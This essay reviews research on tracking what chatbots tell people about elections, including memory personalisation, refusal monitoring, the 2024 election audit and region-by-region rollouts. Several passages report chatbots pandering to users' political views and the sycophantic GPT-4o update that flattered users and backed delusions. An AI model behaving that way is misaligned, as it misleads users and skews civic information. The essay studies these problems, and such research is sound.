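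ChatGPT changed in several ways at once around the 2026 midterms. For CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts just before the vote, and 167 people from the same states do so about a week after it. Some questions named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to these questions before the election and 34 of 616 after it. The share of these answers citing Democracy Works, a non-profit organisation that compiles official voting information, fell from 78% to zero. The average answer shrank from 506 words to 377.

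Citing an official source may have kept ChatGPT from suggesting candidates, but the researchers can't show that it did. They also changed the question from "Who should I vote for?" to "Who should I have voted for?", so they don't know whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the date or the tense. Asking "Which candidate is the closest match?" both times would have settled that, but it would not have shown whether the missing source mattered.

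Several behaviours can change together within one conversation. In *AI Pandering*, language models posing as users with various political views talked to ChatGPT and Grok. As a user's ideology became apparent, the chatbots adjusted how far they agreed, how confidently they stated the same facts, and which news sources they recommended. If a real conservative left such a conversation angrier at Democrats, any of these three changes could be the cause.

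Comparing the users of different chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because people choose which one to use. If people who distrust newspapers prefer Grok, its users will be unusually distrustful regardless of its answers. But researchers can't treat all chatbots as interchangeable either. In the test of seven products that NPR described, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

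Many people also use more than one AI product. Someone might ask ChatGPT at work, use Gemini on the phone, and read AI-written summaries in search results. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes. The same person also reads posts and articles that others wrote with models this person has never used. A complete log of the person's ChatGPT account would leave out all of these other sources.

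### Why nobody knows what people saw

Researchers who study the political effects of television can often watch recordings of old broadcasts, but there is usually no such archive for chatbots. Metaxa and Engler attribute this to language models being dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

Models are *dynamic* because the same question can get a different answer each time and companies adjust models and their default instructions, sometimes without announcing it. Metaxa and Engler's early work suggests that researchers have to repeat a question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result.

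An AI-written search summary disappears when the reader closes the page, and when a chatbot's conversations are saved, the company keeps the record. If no one asked a chatbot about postal voting in March, nobody can find out in November what it would have said.

Models are also built into larger products, with filters, search tools and instructions that change what users see. Two apps can therefore use the same model and give different answers. Researchers often send their questions through an API, an interface for software developers, which may leave out some of these filters, tools and instructions.

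Finally, answers are *personalized*. The Princeton researchers measured this by having each participant ask every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant without access to the memory setting. CITP Blog reports that before the election, memory moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 sd and pulled the answers given to Democrats and those given to Republicans 0.19 sd apart. The standard deviation here measures variation in the answers, not in people's opinions. After the election the pull was 0.08 sd and no longer statistically significant.

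AI judges could be biased, but a simpler measure partly confirms the result. Answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first 56% of the time with memory off and 48% with it on, while the share for Republicans hardly changed. An audit that used a blank account would have missed the answers that either group received.

Companies' published rules are a poor substitute for a record of what people were shown. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares how leading developers planned to handle election questions. For example, OpenAI was integrating information from Democracy Works, while Anthropic planned a banner directing Claude's users to a voting website. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether these policies worked. Even a policy that worked perfectly would not specify most of what a person sees, such as which facts an answer puts first.

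### Keeping a record of what models say

Metaxa and Engler propose *longitudinal monitoring*, which means asking AI systems the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped to build. AI Watchman tracks which social issues a model refuses to write about.

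AI Watchman uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. It asks a model to repeat each page and counts the reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia pages are useful because they are neutral in tone and rarely contain anything a filter should block. In 2025 the system queried GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks, because each round took about ten days.

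Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. Metaxa and Engler add that the rate was back to normal a week later, and a system that checks every two weeks could easily miss a change that brief.

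They say these observations "cannot prove a definitive causal link" to decisions inside the companies. Some of the apparent changes may also be due to chance. The criminal justice category has 40 pages, and GPT-5 refused one of them in August 2025. If refusals were random at that rate, a category of this size would have three or more refusals in about 8% of rounds. With 52 such categories, about four would show at least a tripling in any round even if nothing had changed. Repeating each request would fix this, but fifteen to twenty-five repeats would take 47,000 to 78,000 queries per model per round.

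The method of counting refusals has weaknesses too. Dai and colleagues drew up the list of refusal phrases from each model's first round, so an update that only changed how a model apologises could look like a fall in refusals. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. From mid-August, the researchers shortened such texts and tried again. That would tend to lower the refusal rate, so it doesn't explain the rise for Israel, but a monitoring project has to keep its own procedure stable to measure changes in the models.

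People rarely ask chatbots to recite Wikipedia, and *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from the University of Pennsylvania, says that automated monitoring must mirror real conversations to produce meaningful results. Dai and colleagues could not access ChatGPT itself for AI Watchman, so they approximated it by combining a GPT model's refusals with those of OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

### Sixteen million answers about an election

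The largest such record covers the 2024 presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions in 22 variations each, 12,606 in total, and put them to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

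Some of the questions had answers that should not depend on the news, such as the key dates in the election process. Others asked about things that were changing, such as controversies around a candidate. If a model's answers to the first kind of question shift, the likely cause is a change to the model or the software around it rather than the news.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts, usually mild but persistent across questions. An announced update to GPT-4o in early October accounted for one of these changes, according to *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, an article in the Polish weekly *Polityka*. Others have no known explanation. On 3 September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI changed their answers about election predictions and polls at almost the same time. The researchers suspect that the companies had quietly adjusted their safeguards for the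 campaign, but they can't confirm it.

A fault in software that both sets of queries passed through, such as the third-party web search tools some of the models used, could also make two companies' models change on the same day. But search tools can't explain every shift. MIT CSAIL reports that models without internet access also changed abruptly, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

Cen and colleagues also tested what happens when users reveal who they are. Adding "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to a question changed the answers of every model tested to some degree. When asked about American healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stressed wider access and affordability to a Democrat and market-based solutions to a Republican. Gemini models were the most sensitive.

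MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a summary of a September New York Times article, describes an MIT-led project for the 2026 midterms that documents what major AI systems tell people about elections. Chara Podimata, one of the project's leaders and a co-author of the 2024 study, wants to know how the answers differ by users' demographics, politics and location. MIT Political Science's *Prof. Adam Berinsky receives MITHIC funding for Auditing Large Language Models* names Podimata and Berinsky, a political scientist, as recipients of a grant to audit models during the midterms, apparently for the same work. Podimata told Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, that studies like this should become a staple of every American election. Nobody can collect the answers afterwards, so a researcher studying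 the 2026 vote in 2030 will depend on what somebody recorded at the time.

### The missing outcome

These records contain the answers people read, which give at least an approximation of exposure, but they don't include the outcome, meaning what happened to those people afterwards. MIT CSAIL lists effects on users among areas for future work.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tests whether models follow public opinion by comparing their favourability ratings of the 2024 candidates with five high-quality polls. If the ratings and polls move together, that doesn't show that the models changed public opinion, because both may have responded to the same news. For example, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and voters were presumably revising their views of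 him as well.

With a precise record, researchers could still use an unannounced change as a natural experiment. If GPT-5 refused abortion questions for one week and nothing else about it changed, they could compare people who asked that week with people who asked a week earlier. AI Watchman covers many topics, which would help them check that nothing else had changed. But the refusals began just as Texas was passing its bill, when abortion was in the news and different people were probably asking about it. Cen and colleagues suggest that some of the shifts they found may have been developers' reactions to debates or scandals. If so, models tend to change when public opinion has other reasons to change.

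The Princeton method comes closest to connecting a model's behaviour with its effect on people, because the same people answer survey questions and let researchers record what their own chatbots tell them. Researchers could survey participants again months later, but they would need far more than 160, since by the sample-size rule detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per group.

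### A fault that single conversations revealed

OpenAI was able to withdraw the overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days in April 2025 without this kind of tracing, because users could see the fault in their own chats. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery, including support for delusions.

OpenAI could reverse the update without knowing which part of it caused the problem. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, and OpenAI withdrew them all, losing a few days of whatever benefits they had brought.

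Withdrawing a model works much less well against a diffuse effect. If researchers showed in 2030 that chatbots had been making people more hostile since 2026, a developer could hardly go back to a four-year-old model. People would also keep some of the views and habits they had formed, as some users of X seem to have done after their algorithmic feed was switched off.

OpenAI says that before April it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, and it promised to add one. Such a test can keep a visible fault from returning, but someone has to set its threshold by deciding how much agreeableness is too much. People can't detect a slow effect on a country from a conversation that everyone finds pleasant.

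### Releasing a change region by region

The most direct way to trace a slow effect is a *staged rollout*, in which the developer releases a change to randomly chosen regions first and compares them with the rest. Because whole regions receive the change, the estimate includes at least the effects that spread between people in the same region.

Suppose 25 regions get a more agreeable chatbot and 25 keep the old one. Over the trial, average hostility in each region also changes for local reasons, typically by 0.05 sd. Because each region counts as one observation, the smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is

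2.8 × 0.05 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.04 sd

This assumes that researchers measure each region's average perfectly. If they instead survey 1,000 people per region before the trial and a different 1,000 after it, they need 100,000 interviews and the threshold rises to about 0.053 sd. Detecting an effect of 0.02 sd would take about 98 regions in each group even with perfect measurement.

Low take-up makes this harder. If one person in five uses the chatbot and nobody else is affected, users must shift by 0.2 sd on average to produce a shift of 0.04 sd across the whole population. That is about ten times the individual effect described in the statistics section as worth looking for.

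A staged rollout could also separate bundled changes. OpenAI says it tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into one updated model, so it could presumably build versions with only some of them. Three changes give eight possible versions. If the developer spreads these evenly over the 50 regions, about 25 regions have the more agreeable behaviour and 25 don't, and the same is true of the changes to refusals and sources. The trial can then estimate all three effects, each with the same threshold of 0.04 sd, as long as the effects add up. The threshold for detecting whether one change strengthens the effect of another is higher, at about 0.08 sd.

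Contamination would weaken any such trial, because people travel, share screenshots, and read national newspapers whose reporters may have the new version. If a quarter of the effect leaks into the comparison regions, the difference between the groups shrinks by a quarter and the trial needs almost 1.8 times as many regions. Using larger regions reduces the leakage but leaves fewer regions to assign. A trial that split whole American states into two equal groups could have at most 25 in each.

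The trial would also have to be long, because in the invented model of monthly pushes, the effect on a user takes about a year to reach 0.046 sd. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch. During the trial, it would have to hold such updates back or give them to both groups at once, while competitors kept improving their products. Half the regions would have a chatbot that the company considers worse, and some customers there would leave.

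Asking for consent is difficult when a trial assigns a whole region, since the trial is partly meant to measure effects on people who don't use the chatbot. Companies already run A/B tests on their users, and an ordinary launch exposes everyone without their consent. But if the behaviour under test favoured one party, a trial just large enough to detect its effect could decide close elections in the regions that received it. In the bell-curve model of a close election, a shift of 0.04 sd towards one party turns a 50–50 split into 51.6 to 48.4.

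Outside researchers can't run such a trial without the developer, but they may need little data from it. If they did their own surveys, a basic analysis would require only a list of which regions received which version and when, and a log of every other change. They would need the log because a developer may change what the comparison group sees, as Meta did with its feed during its 2020 trials. Metaxa and Engler doubt that companies will volunteer much, arguing that two decades of social media research show voluntary access to be unreliable. They also want legal protection for researchers, since some platforms have taken legal action against research they disliked.

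### Whether correction needs full attribution

If tracing an effect from a behaviour to a whole population is this hard, it matters whether anyone has to do it before correcting a model. Some would say yes, because a developer who doesn't know which behaviour caused the harm can only guess at the remedy and may make things worse. Others would accept evidence for each link of the causal chain. Metaxa and Engler lean towards the second view, at least for policy, since they want monitoring to inform regulation even though their own examples don't establish causes.

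Public health has precedents for acting on evidence about the separate links in a causal chain. Governments took lead out of petrol partly because engines put lead into the air, children absorbed it, and lead in the blood harmed their development. They didn't have to work out how many IQ points a particular child had lost to a particular brand of petrol. The harm was also diffuse, since a small loss can't be detected in one child.

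For chatbots, the causal chain might be that training makes a model more agreeable, users hear more arguments for their own side, their views become more extreme as a result, and the shift lasts and spreads. Researchers can study each step with audits and trials of a manageable size, but the errors multiply. If three of the steps are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the final estimate could be 27 times too high or too low.

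An estimate that vague could justify a small precaution if its direction were certain, but the direction can be wrong even when each link in the causal chain looks sound. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But when a large trial compared several of these drugs with a placebo, patients on two of the drugs died at a higher rate than patients on the placebo.

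Most experts expected Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices apart, but it brought them closer together, apparently because its answers were also informative. A behaviour can affect people in several ways at once, and a chain of evidence covers only the one that researchers thought of.

An agreeable manner may keep people talking to a chatbot that corrects their mistakes, so removing it could do harm. Lead had no comparable benefit for the children who breathed it in. The possible harm is a good reason to ask for more than evidence of separate causal links before changing an ordinary, popular behaviour.

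Requiring full attribution as a general rule is still too strict. Copilot gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in four, according to NPR, and Microsoft doesn't need to know the effect on turnout before correcting them. OpenAI also withdrew the GPT-4o update without relying on a population study. In both cases the behaviour is bad whatever its wider effects, and correcting it takes little effort.

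The hard cases are behaviours that look harmless or pleasant in a single conversation. A developer can act on partial evidence in these cases too. For example, it might make a model slightly less agreeable because a more sycophantic version of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people together less. But unless the developer measures the outcome, it won't learn whether the change helped, and its next decision will be no better informed. Since the corrected version has to be released anyway, releasing it first in randomly chosen regions would at least give researchers a chance to find out.
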